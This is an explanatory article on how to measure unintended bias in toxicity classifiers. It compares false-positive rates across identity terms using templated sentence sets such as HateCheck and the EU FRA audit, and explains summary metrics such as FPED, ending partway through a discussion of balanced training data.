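# Measuring unintended bias in text classifiers by comparing false-positive rates across identity terms

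## What is measured, and why classifiers flag harmless sentences about some groups

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how abusive a text is, usually from 0 to 1. News sites and social platforms use these scores to decide which comments to hide, delete or send to a moderator. Early classifiers gave high scores to some harmless sentences, and the standard example is "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that the first models they trained on Wikipedia discussion comments scored such sentences as toxic. All five authors worked at Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind Perspective API, a free scoring service widely used by researchers and publishers.

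Perspective also gave higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named certain groups. *A Critical Audit of Accuracy and Demographic Biases within Toxicity Detection Tools* (Jiang, 2020) reprints its scores from August 2017: 0.20 for "I am a man", 0.42 for "I am a woman", 0.57 for "I am a gay man", 0.80 for "I am a black man" and 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman". Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, drew attention to the pattern by typing self-descriptions into the tool, according to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). A Jigsaw spokesperson replied that the company expected some false positives while the tool improved.

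Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, got Perspective scores of 0.08 for "I am a person", 0.03 for "I am a tall person" and 0.44 for "I am a deaf person", so an extra adjective does not explain the high scores. Sentences that are not self-descriptions can also score high. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides, Vasserman gives a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" under a naively trained model.

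### From a score to an error rate

A text counts as flagged when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the commenting software Talk, describes a typical arrangement with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, Talk warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it goes to a moderator instead of appearing on the page. On the August 2017 scores, "I am a gay man" would have passed at this threshold and "I am a gay black woman" would have triggered the warning, but both would have triggered it at a threshold of 0.5.

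The score is also easy to misread as a probability, but 0.57 does not mean that 57% of similar comments are toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section.

Once a threshold is set, each text falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it. The invented counts below describe 1,100 comments that people have already labelled. Of these, 100 contain a particular identity term, which is a word or phrase that names a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Those 100 are the subgroup, and the other 1,000 are the background.

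| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 36 | 864 | 900 | FPR = 36/900 = 4% |
| Background, harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 | FNR = 20/100 = 20% |
| Subgroup, harmless | 12 | 28 | 40 | FPR = 12/40 = 30% |
| Subgroup, harmful | 57 | 3 | 60 | FNR = 3/60 = 5% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. Here the classifier scores everything in the subgroup too high, which raises the subgroup's FPR and lowers its FNR. Someone who looked only at the pooled FPR, about 5% (48 false positives among 940 harmless comments), would not notice the problem.

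A moderator may instead ask what share of the flagged comments were harmless. That share is 36 of 116 (31%) in the background and 12 of 69 (17%) in the subgroup. On this measure the classifier looks better on the subgroup, but only because harmful comments are so common there. The FPR avoids this problem because its denominator includes only harmless comments.

Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. In the training portion of Civil Comments, a large public set of news-site comments, 8% of examples are toxic, so a classifier that never flags anything is right 92% of the time, according to TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab*.

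### What counts as unintended bias

Every classifier is supposed to treat some texts differently from others. A toxicity model, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores. But its designers did not intend its scores to depend on the gender or religion of the people a comment mentions, and Dixon and colleagues call such dependence unintended bias.

The working definition narrows the general idea that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. For text, the comparison is first between comments *about* some groups and comments about others, and then between comments that contain particular identity terms and comments that contain others. The last version is the one a tester can apply, because a computer can search for a word.

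Selecting comments by listed terms excludes a comment about gay people that uses none of those terms and includes a comment about a black car. Dixon and colleagues used a hand-made list of 51 terms, called their approach a first step, and noted that "white" and "black" cause problems because they have many uses.

They also separate bias, which is a property of the model, from unfairness, which is a harm to people. Take a model that scores every comment with the word "gay" above the threshold, toxic or not. Whom this same bias harms depends on how a website uses the scores. If the website deletes whatever the model flags, people can no longer easily discuss subjects where the word naturally comes up. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with "gay" appear sooner and people who wrote without the word wait longer. If the moderators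 release each batch all at once, the reading order may harm no author.

Hutchinson and colleagues add that some moderators may begin with the lowest scores, so that comments with high scores wait instead. They also consider software that asks writers to reconsider a comment before posting. Nobody loses a post this way, but people who write about disability are told more often than others that their wording is a problem. Later, developers of language models ran Perspective over their training text and removed what it flagged. As Hartmann and colleagues describe, this removes text about the over-flagged groups before the new model can learn from it. To work out who is harmed by an FPR gap, a tester therefore also has to know how the flags are used.

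### Where the association comes from

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to their training data: 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each one as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of comments overall. In a held-out sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the number that matters to a model, the chance that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word:

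P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the full set of 159,686. Of these, 57.4% were toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall. The word was roughly 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones.

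Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels, and a model that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity fits these labels better than one that ignores the word. To fit them better still, the model would have to learn which surrounding words separate an insult from a self-description, which requires examples of both. The whole dataset had about 370 harmless comments containing "gay", and Dixon and colleagues argue that with so few, nothing in training pushes the model to make the distinction. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) makes the more general point that these systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels unless something constrains them. In "I am a gay man", the other four words carry almost no information, so "gay" determines the score. The sentence is also short,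 and toxic comments in this dataset tended to be short.

This bias can arise even when raters make no mistakes. Jigsaw audited the labels and found them correct, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a training page for developers. The page attributes the problem to a training set in which *most* comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The Wikipedia counts from Zhang and colleagues are less lopsided. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

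| Term | Comments with the term | Share toxic | Harmless comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 370 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 133 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 91 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 219 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 976 |
| All comments | 159,686 | 9.6% | 144,000 |

"Gay" is the only term with a share above one half, but any share above 9.6% can lead the model to raise the score.

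The counts do not predict every score. "Black" is close to the average and has the most harmless examples of the five terms, but Perspective gave "I am a black man" 0.80, well above "I am a gay man". Jigsaw also had comments from the *New York Times* to work with, which may have had a different balance. Many of the harmless Wikipedia uses probably refer to the colour, so a model would learn little from them about black people.

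Borkan and colleagues write that the same result can also come from the make-up of the people who post online, the prejudices of labellers, and how items are chosen for labelling. Hutchinson and colleagues looked at the topics that appear alongside a term. Among 4,889 news comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% in the whole dataset, and these comments mentioned homelessness, guns and drugs unusually often. For the Wikipedia models, the evidence that imbalance was a cause is fairly strong, because Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms, retrained, and saw the differences between terms shrink.

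Those were small networks from 2017, but the problem persists in a different form. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still describes classifiers that treat identity terms as signs of toxicity and so penalise neutral and anti-racist comments. Large language models, which many sites now use for moderation, also flag harmless comments, but single words explain less of the problem. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the false positives from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, contained no offensive term. Across the eleven models they compared, larger models generally had lower FPRs than smaller ones from the same family, and putting a topic cue before a comment could change the rate. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that most false-positive gaps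 between groups in recent language models also shrink when every group is tested with the same sentences.

### Equalized odds, and why false positives come first

The fairness standard behind these comparisons comes from work on decisions about people, such as loans. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it equalized odds. Once the true answer is known, group membership should tell you nothing more about the classifier's decision. For two groups of texts, A and B, that means:

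P(flagged | A, harmless) = P(flagged | B, harmless)

P(flagged | A, harmful) = P(flagged | B, harmful)

The first line requires equal FPRs, and the second requires equal true-positive rates, which is equivalent to requiring equal FNRs. The invented classifier above fails both requirements, with FPRs of 30% and 4% and FNRs of 5% and 20%.

Demographic parity, a simpler rule, requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that this rules out even a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in the share that should be flagged. In the example, a perfect classifier would flag 60% of the subgroup and 10% of the background, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. A classifier that flags nothing also satisfies equalized odds, because its FPR is 0% and its FNR is 100% for every group. A tester should therefore report each group's rates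 as well as the gaps between groups.

Both rates also depend on the texts being correctly labeled as harmless or not. Borkan and colleagues call this a significant assumption that does not always hold. Dixon and colleagues largely avoided the problem by generating 77,000 test sentences whose wording leaves little doubt about the label.

Of the two rates, the FPR takes priority partly because of how the classifiers are used. Google (2019) gives content moderation as their main use and warns that a model that keeps marking one kind of harmless comment as toxic will silence the people who write it. The training data are another reason to focus on the FPR, since a word that a model has learned to associate with abuse raises the scores of harmless comments that contain it. Hardt and colleagues propose a weaker standard, equal opportunity, under which people who deserve the good outcome should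 have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. In moderation, the good outcome is that a comment stays up, and harmless comments deserve it, so equal opportunity means equal FPRs.

A tester who measures only false-positive rates can miss hate that the classifier fails to flag. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective, which flagged harmless text about LGBTQ people too often, also under-detected hate against marginalised groups. Raising the threshold for flagging text lowers the false-positive rate but lets more of that hate through.

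### The group in the text and the group of the author

The subgroups here are the identities mentioned in a text. Vasserman states explicitly that the identity of the author or recipient plays no part. This choice is partly practical, since information about authors and readers is often unavailable, as Dixon and colleagues note.

A classifier can also be biased against certain authors without reacting to any identity term. Fortune (2019) reported that researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence found that Perspective often rated comments in African-American vernacular as toxic. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared harmless posts in African-American English and standard English, and found a higher FPR for the former across the range of thresholds. Because such posts need not mention race, swapping "black" for "white" in a test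 sentence would not reveal this bias.

In practice the two kinds of bias often affect the same people. Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, as Hutchinson and colleagues observe, so a classifier that over-flags the word "deaf" will over-flag deaf writers. How much more often they are flagged than other writers depends on how much they write about deafness, which a test built on identity terms does not measure.

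## Building a set of templated sentences

A template is a sentence with an empty slot, such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person". A tester fills the slot with each identity term in turn and runs every version through the classifier. Only the term changes, so if the classifier flags "I am a Muslim person" and passes "I am a Buddhist person", the term caused the difference. This conclusion is harder to draw from real comments, because comments about Muslims and comments about Buddhists also differ in topic and tone.

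The work has six steps: choose the identity terms, write harmless and harmful templates, fix the label of each template, fill every slot with every term, have people check the results, and balance the set. Dixon and colleagues put their 51 terms into templates like these:

| Template | Label |
|---|---|
| "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything" | Harmless |
| "[IDENTITY] people are just like everyone else" | Harmless |
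| "[IDENTITY] people are gross and universally terrible" | Harmful |

Half of the 77,000 templated sentences are toxic. Every identity term appears equally often, in about 1,500 sentences, and the 750 or so that are harmless are used to calculate the term's false-positive rate.

Two later sets were built differently. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), an audit by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), used only nine templates but varied the verbs and adjectives in them. *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), has 460 templates that cover many kinds of hateful and harmless expression.

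### Choosing the identity terms

A test can only find bias against terms on its list. FRA notes that in German, the choice of a word such as "Asylant" (asylum seeker) or "Flüchtling" (refugee) could determine whether a test detects a bias at all. The list also needs groups that the classifier probably treats well, because the test measures differences between groups. Dixon and colleagues' list includes "heterosexual", "male" and "Canadian" as well as "gay", "transgender" and "Muslim".

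Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, built a list of identity terms for a single group. They took synonyms for "woman" from a thesaurus, added the plurals, and dropped terms such as "gentlewoman" that appeared fewer than three times in their tweets. They dropped rare terms because a model's response to a word absent from its training data may come from some other part of the system. That makes sense for studying what a model learned from its training data, but someone deciding whether to use a classifier should keep the rare terms, since users will write them.

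Each term then needs a grammatical form. Most of Dixon and colleagues' terms are adjectives, which fit "I am a [IDENTITY] person" but not always "I hate all [IDENTITY]", as in "I hate all deaf". A plural noun would fit, but English has none for deaf people. For other groups, the noun can have a different tone from the adjective. FRA found a higher FPR for "gays" than for "gay", so a test that compares "gays" with "Irish people" mixes the effect of the group with the effect of the noun. The safest form in English is an adjective followed by "person" or "people", used for every group. German and Italian also have masculine and feminine forms of many terms, and a tester who includes both can report them separately.

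Some identity terms, such as "black" and "straight", have other meanings. Adding "person" makes the meaning clear to a human reader, but what the classifier learned from the word's other uses may still affect its score. FRA suspected a similar problem with "Christian", which is also a first name. Its English models gave "I am Christian" an average score of 5% and "I am Muslim" 72%. The use of "Christian" as a name cannot explain much of that gap, because "I am Buddhist" scored only 11%.

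Slurs do not belong in the same slot as ordinary identity terms. A slur may be affectionate when a member of the group uses it and insulting when an outsider does, so "I am a [SLUR]" has no label that everyone would accept. HateCheck has a separate slot for slurs, in sentences that are hateful whichever slur fills it. It also includes handwritten sentences that use slurs in a friendly, "reclaimed" way.

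### Writing the templates and fixing their labels

The right label for a templated sentence depends on what the classifier should detect. Dixon and colleagues' classifier detects toxic comments, meaning those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. One of their toxic templates is "I am a [IDENTITY] person and I hate your guts and think you suck". Röttger and colleagues define hate speech more narrowly, as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. The template is not hate speech by that definition, because the speaker's group is not the target. A toxicity classifier would be right to flag it, but a tester using hate-speech labels would count that as a false positive.

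A template's label also has to be correct for every term that fills the slot. "[IDENTITY] are parasites" is hateful when the term is "Muslims", but HateCheck treats "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because artists are not a protected group. FRA's German sentences included plumbers as well as ethnic and religious groups. Occupations are a useful comparison when testing a classifier of offensive speech, but in a test of a hate-speech classifier they would change the label of every harmful template.

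A term can also make a sentence awkward without changing its label. "I am [IDENTITY]" works with "Catholic" but not with "teenage", which is on Dixon and colleagues' list. If the classifier gives "I am teenage" an unusual score, the grammar may be the reason. The tester should either remove the template for every term or remove the term from the whole set. Removing only the awkward sentence would mean that the terms no longer share the same templates, so the comparison would not be exact.

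A test of false positives also needs harmful templates, because a classifier that flags nothing would otherwise pass. Harmful templates are most informative when paired with harmless ones that differ by only a word or two. Nozza and colleagues pair "[IDENTITY] should be protected" with "[IDENTITY] should be killed", and HateCheck pairs "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". FRA included a harder pair, in which "I think that all [IDENTITY] should be killed" calls for violence and "I hate if someone thinks that all [IDENTITY] should be killed" objects to it. FRA's English models gave the objection considerably higher scores than the call for violence, probably because the objection contains "hate".

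The number of templates matters more than the number of sentences. FRA's nine templates produced over 7,300 English sentences, about 800 per template, while HateCheck's 460 templates produced 3,495, or between seven and eight per template. FRA's set is twice as large but covers far fewer phrasings, and a small change in wording can change a classifier's output. Classifiers also tend to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, so 800 of them contain much less information than 800 separately written sentences.

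### Checking and balancing the set

Röttger and colleagues point out that Dixon and colleagues did not have anyone validate their labels. The risk of mislabeling is small with templates as blunt as Dixon's, but it grows as the sentences become more realistic.

HateCheck checked its 3,901 sentences thoroughly. It trained ten annotators and gave each of them about 2,000 sentences, so that five people labelled every sentence. The annotators could also mark a sentence as unrealistic. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. HateCheck removed the other 22, along with every other sentence from the same templates, to keep the number of sentences equal across groups. This removed 173 sentences in total and left 3,728.

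It is essential that every group has the same templates, and so the same number of sentences. For the FPR, the balance between harmful and harmless sentences matters less than the number of harmless sentences each group has. Dixon and colleagues, Nozza and colleagues and FRA all aimed for half and half, while 69% of HateCheck is hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* counts 421 HateCheck templates that all seven groups share. Only 96 of them are harmless, so a single sentence moves a group's FPR by about one percentage point. Anyone mainly interested in false positives should write more than 96 harmless templates.

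### The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights audit

FRA wanted to test offensive-speech classifiers for ethnic and gender bias. Because most such classifiers are proprietary, the agency trained its own from public collections of social media posts: over 90,000 tweets in English, about 42,000 in German, and about 108,000 Italian posts from Facebook and Twitter. In each language it built three models:

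- a word-count model, which looks at the words in a post and ignores their order;
- an embedding model, a neural network that starts from numerical representations of words learned from other text;
- a language model, BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of text how words depend on their neighbours.

The research team then wrote the nine templates, among them "You are a smart [IDENTITY]", and labelled the resulting sentences itself. About half of the sentences were offensive. The German and Italian sets were twice as large as the English one because their sentences had masculine and feminine versions. Running each set through its three models gave over 110,000 predictions.

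In English, the models flagged on average 60% of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". FRA's precision and recall figures imply an FPR of roughly 14% for the whole English set. For the same three groups of terms, the models missed only 11–20% of the offensive sentences, while for most other terms they missed about half. The models therefore scored sentences with these three groups of terms too high, whether the sentences were harmless or offensive.

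All three English models over-flagged these terms. The effect was strongest in the word-count model, which was trained only on the tweets, so FRA concludes that the tweets were part of the cause. But the FPR for "Jew" was higher in the embedding model, which FRA takes to mean that some bias was already present in the ready-made embeddings.

The groups that the models over-flagged differed by language. In German, "refugee" had the highest average FPR, but results varied sharply between models. The language model flagged virtually every sentence with the word, while the embedding model flagged about one in five harmless sentences and missed half of the offensive ones. The German models also flagged at least a third of harmless sentences about Muslims, foreigners and Roma. In Italian, average FPRs reached 66–85% for terms for Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. Terms with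 high FNRs often referred to groups that people do not usually see as disadvantaged, such as Europeans, Germans, Italians and Buddhists, although "Eritrean" also had a high FNR. FRA attributes many of the misses in English to the models' general weakness on invented sentences.

The number and gender of a term also made a difference. "Europeans" had a higher FNR than "European", just as "gays" had a higher FPR than "gay". Across all the gendered terms, the FPRs were:

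| Model | German, feminine | German, masculine | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count | 21% | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| Embedding | 17% | 26% | 55% | 63% |
| Language model | 17% | 14% | 40% | 27% |

The embedding models flagged harmless masculine terms more often than feminine ones, the language models did the reverse, and the word-count models showed little difference. The direction also varied between terms within one language. In Italian, "I am Muslim" scored 90% on average in the feminine and 78% in the masculine, while "I am Jewish" scored 47% in the feminine and 67% in the masculine. A test that used only masculine forms, the dictionary default, would have missed these differences.

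FRA cautions that its results may not apply to other classifiers, since they varied even among its own nine models. Its sentences had no context, such as who was speaking to whom, and people may disagree with the research team about what is offensive. It adds that a biased prediction does not necessarily lead to discrimination if a trained person reviews the flagged posts.

The agency's technical annex reports that all the models did worse on the invented sentences than on real posts. For the English models, the chance that an offensive text scored higher than a harmless one fell from 96–97% on tweets to 80–87% on templates. The absolute FPRs are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a real platform, but comparisons between terms are sounder because every term was tested in the same sentences. The German embedding model's results are the least trustworthy. When FRA retrained it ten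 times, the results varied widely and performance dropped sharply, and the agency could not establish why.

### HateCheck and its types of expression

FRA's templates mostly vary who is mentioned, while HateCheck also varies how the mention is used. To decide what to include, Röttger and colleagues read earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried about counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes a hateful remark to condemn it. From an initial list of 59 types of expression, Röttger and colleagues kept those that fit in a single English text and have a clear label. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

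The final set has 18 hateful types and 11 harmless ones. It covers women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The table lists the harmless types, with the share of each that Perspective flagged in December 2020 using a 50% threshold on its "identity attack" score.

| Harmless type | Example | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die." | 133 | 96% |
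| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 84% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." | 141 | 82% |
| Reclaimed slurs | A speaker uses a slur for their own group | 81 | 72% |
| Positive statements | "I love [IDENTITY]." | 189 | 46% |
| Other meanings of slurs | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 37% |
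| Abuse of unprotected groups | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 37% |
| Neutral statements | "We are a group of [IDENTITY]." | 126 | 16% |
| Abuse of individuals | "You make me sick." | 65 | 15% |
| Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 5% |
| Harmless swearing | Someone curses about a bad day | 100 | 2% |

The FPR would have been 16% with only neutral statements and more than 80% with only counter-speech. An overall FPR from a templated set therefore depends heavily on the mix of templates and shouldn't be quoted as the classifier's error rate in use.

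Comparisons between groups do not have this problem as long as the templates are identical. On the shared templates, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. Those figures combine hateful and harmless sentences, so groups with similar accuracy can still have different FPRs if a higher FPR is offset by a lower FNR.

Only some of the groups have reclaimed slurs or slurs with other meanings, so a comparison between groups has to leave these cases out. These cases are still worth testing, because a classifier that flags reclaimed slurs penalises the people the slurs target. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one type of expression shows only that the classifier lacks one weakness. They recommend testing classifiers on real hate speech as well as on HateCheck.

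### Versions in other languages

Translating the templates word for word does not work well. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers adapt the English sentences to ten languages for *Multilingual HateCheck*, producing 36,582 test sentences. Their German slots specify gender, number and case, because a Jewish man is "der Jude" as a subject and "den Juden" as an object. They chose seven groups separately for each language, so the Hindi version includes lower-caste people. They dropped sentences that use reclaimed slurs or the other meanings of slur words, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

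Three annotators checked each sentence and disagreed with the intended labels more often than the English annotators had. The language experts attributed most of this to annotators not following the guidelines. The authors kept every sentence but published the individual labels, so testers can filter out the disputed cases. Because the sentences differ between languages, an FPR of 30% in Polish and 40% in Arabic would not show that a classifier is worse in Arabic.

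*HateCheckHIn* (2022) also covers Hindi. It takes 28 types of expression from HateCheck and adds six multilingual ones. Every model tested did very poorly on those six.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, produced sets in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, following a similar project for Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singapore English. Local experts consulted each country's laws to choose the groups, which is why the Philippine and Vietnamese sets include people living with HIV. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, and two native speakers per language corrected or replaced the drafts. Native speakers then labelled 16,415 of the filled-in sentences, with three people labelling each one. The researchers kept the 13,579 sentences for which all three agreed with the intended label and did not object to the wording. Counter-speech was still the hardest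 type for the recent language models they tested.

### Sentences written by language models

Templated sentences are short and stiff, and they ignore differences in what people write about different groups. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to fix this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write new sentences for each group and most of HateCheck's types of expression. A second model removed sentences that did not match the request. To test for negated hate, for example, it checked that the sentence contained a negation, deleted it, and checked that the rest was hateful. The filtering left 4,731 of the 5,874 sentences. These were more varied than HateCheck's and, by an automatic measure, more natural.

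The labels were less reliable, with about 93% correct among the sentences that people checked. One sentence labeled as non-hateful abuse of an unprotected group calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals, although HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers sexual orientation. If a classifier correctly flags that sentence, the test counts a false positive. GPT-3.5 also struggled to write sentences that use reclaimed slurs or the non-hateful meanings of words that can be slurs, and Jin and colleagues suggest having people write these instead.

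Ng and colleagues had a similar experience with a newer model. They generated 19,802 sentences and had annotators check 400. The annotators gave the intended label to 80–91% of these, depending on the language, compared with 95–98% of the templated sentences. The generated sentences were often a different type of expression from the one requested.

Generated sentences can also be easier to classify. HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier from 2021, gave harmless sentences an average score of 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on GPT-HateCheck. A tester who switched from HateCheck to GPT-HateCheck could mistake the lower score for an improvement in the classifier.

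The bigger drawback for measuring gaps between groups is that each group gets different sentences. HateCheck uses the neutral statement "We are a group of [IDENTITY]" for every group, but one of GPT-3.5's neutral statements about trans people explains gender dysphoria and calls it distressing. If a classifier flags that sentence, the tester can't tell whether "transgender" or "distressing" triggered the flag. Ng and colleagues avoid this problem by using language models to draft templates, which people then correct and use for every group.

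## Computing and summarising false-positive rates for each identity term

The classifier scores every sentence in the templated set. A tester then uses these scores to measure unintended bias in five steps: fix one threshold, compute the false-positive rate (FPR) for each term, compute the overall FPR, plot the terms' rates side by side, and summarise the differences in a single number. The last step is optional and loses the most information.

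### One threshold for every term

The tester must use the same threshold for every identity term, because choosing a separate threshold for each could make any gap in false-positive rates disappear. A shared threshold also matches how a website would use the classifier. For example, a website that hides comments scoring above 0.8 does so whichever group a comment mentions. If a website already uses the classifier, the tester should use that website's threshold.

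Dixon and colleagues had no such threshold to copy. They also had several models to compare, and a score of 0.6 from one model need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. They therefore used the equal-error-rate threshold, the score at which a model's FPR and FNR are the same. To find it, a tester starts with a threshold so low that the classifier flags nearly everything, then raises it until the falling FPR meets the rising FNR. Dixon and colleagues found each model's threshold using 31,866 ordinary Wikipedia comments instead of the templates, then applied it to all of that model's templated sentences.

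This threshold makes the two error rates equal, but not the number of mistakes of each kind. About 3,060 of those comments were toxic and 28,800 were harmless. If both rates were 10%, the model would miss about 306 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 2,880 harmless ones, which is more than the roughly 2,750 toxic comments it would catch. Many moderators would want a higher threshold. The equal error rate is a reasonable basis for comparing research models, but the gaps it produces may not match those on a site with a different threshold.

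Comparing each group's typical score instead of its FPR can be misleading, because most harmless texts score far below any threshold. In *How AI Fails*, the median score was around 0.05 for posts in African-American English and close to 0 for posts in standard English. Someone who compared only the medians might dismiss the difference as trivial. The gap in FPR came from the minority of posts with high scores, which are the posts a moderation system acts on.

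### Computing the rates and the equality difference

A term's FPR is calculated using only the harmless sentences that contain it, while the overall FPR uses all the harmless sentences. Here is an invented example with four terms, each of which appears in 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful sentences. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Term | Harmless, flagged | FPR | Gap from overall FPR | Harmful, missed | FNR | Gap from overall FNR |
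|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 300 | 30% | +15 | 40 | 4% | −11 |
| Muslim | 180 | 18% | +3 | 100 | 10% | −5 |
| deaf | 100 | 10% | −5 | 180 | 18% | +3 |
| Canadian | 20 | 2% | −13 | 280 | 28% | +13 |
| All four | 600 of 4,000 | 15% | | 600 of 4,000 | 15% | |

Dixon and colleagues summarise such a table with two sums. The False Positive Equality Difference (FPED) adds up the gaps in FPR, ignoring their signs, and the False Negative Equality Difference (FNED) does the same for the FNR. If FPR_t and FNR_t are the rates for term t, then:

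FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|

For the four terms:

FPED = 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.36

FNED = 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.32

If both sums are zero, every term has the same error rates and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. The two measures became common in research on toxic speech, and the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) includes them.

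The FPED of 0.36 combines 18 points from the terms above the overall rate (15 + 3) and 18 from the terms below it (5 + 13), so it does not mean that the classifier over-flags some group by 36 points. The two halves are always equal when every term has the same number of harmless sentences, because the overall rate is then the average of the terms' rates.

A classifier can have a low FPED and still be inaccurate, since one that flags nothing has an FPED of zero. Zhang and colleagues reported a milder case, in which they trained a model to detect sexist tweets and tested it on templates that mentioned men or women. It had an FPED of 0.147 and an AUC of 0.673. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they switched to word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender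 associations, FPED fell by two thirds, to 0.049. But AUC also fell, to 0.624, which means the model had become worse at telling sexist sentences from harmless ones. A tester should always report a measure of accuracy alongside FPED.

### Plotting the terms

A plot shows which terms the classifier over-flags and by how much. Dixon and colleagues put 50 terms along the horizontal axis and the FPR on the vertical axis. They trained each model ten times, because results vary slightly with the random starting values, and drew one dot per training run. A gap between a term and the others is a stable effect of the training data if the term's ten dots sit close together and far from the other terms' dots, but depends partly on the starting values if the ten dots scatter widely. Their plots for different models list the terms in the same order, so a reader can follow "gay" or "deaf" from one plot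 to the next.

Zhang and colleagues instead plotted each term's signed gap from the overall rate. For a model trained on Civil Comments, "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" had higher FPRs than average, while "straight" had a higher FNR. The plot makes the direction of each gap clear but doesn't show how often the classifier flags harmless text in general, so a tester who uses it should print the overall rate beside it.

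### The experiment with balanced training data

Dixon and colleagues developed FPED to find out whether they could reduce the bias they had traced to their training data. They compared three versions of the same small neural network:

- a baseline, trained on the original Wikipedia comments;
- a balanced model, trained on the same comments plus 4,620 harmless texts that contained over-flagged identity terms;
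- a control, trained on the same comments plus 4,620 texts chosen at random.

The extra texts came from Wikipedia articles. For each affected term, the researchers added texts until the share of toxic ones fell to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts because the network was sensitive to length. Rather than label every added text by hand, they assumed that published articles are not toxic. When they checked 1,000 texts, 99.5% were non-toxic.

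| | Baseline | Control | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED, as published | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED, as published | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The published FPEDs are too large to come from a single model. No term's FPR can differ from the overall rate by more than 1, so the FPED for 50 terms cannot exceed 50. If every term has the same number of harmless sentences, the limit is 25. A classifier reaches it by flagging every sentence for half of the terms and none for the other half, which puts each term's FPR 0.5 away from the overall rate.

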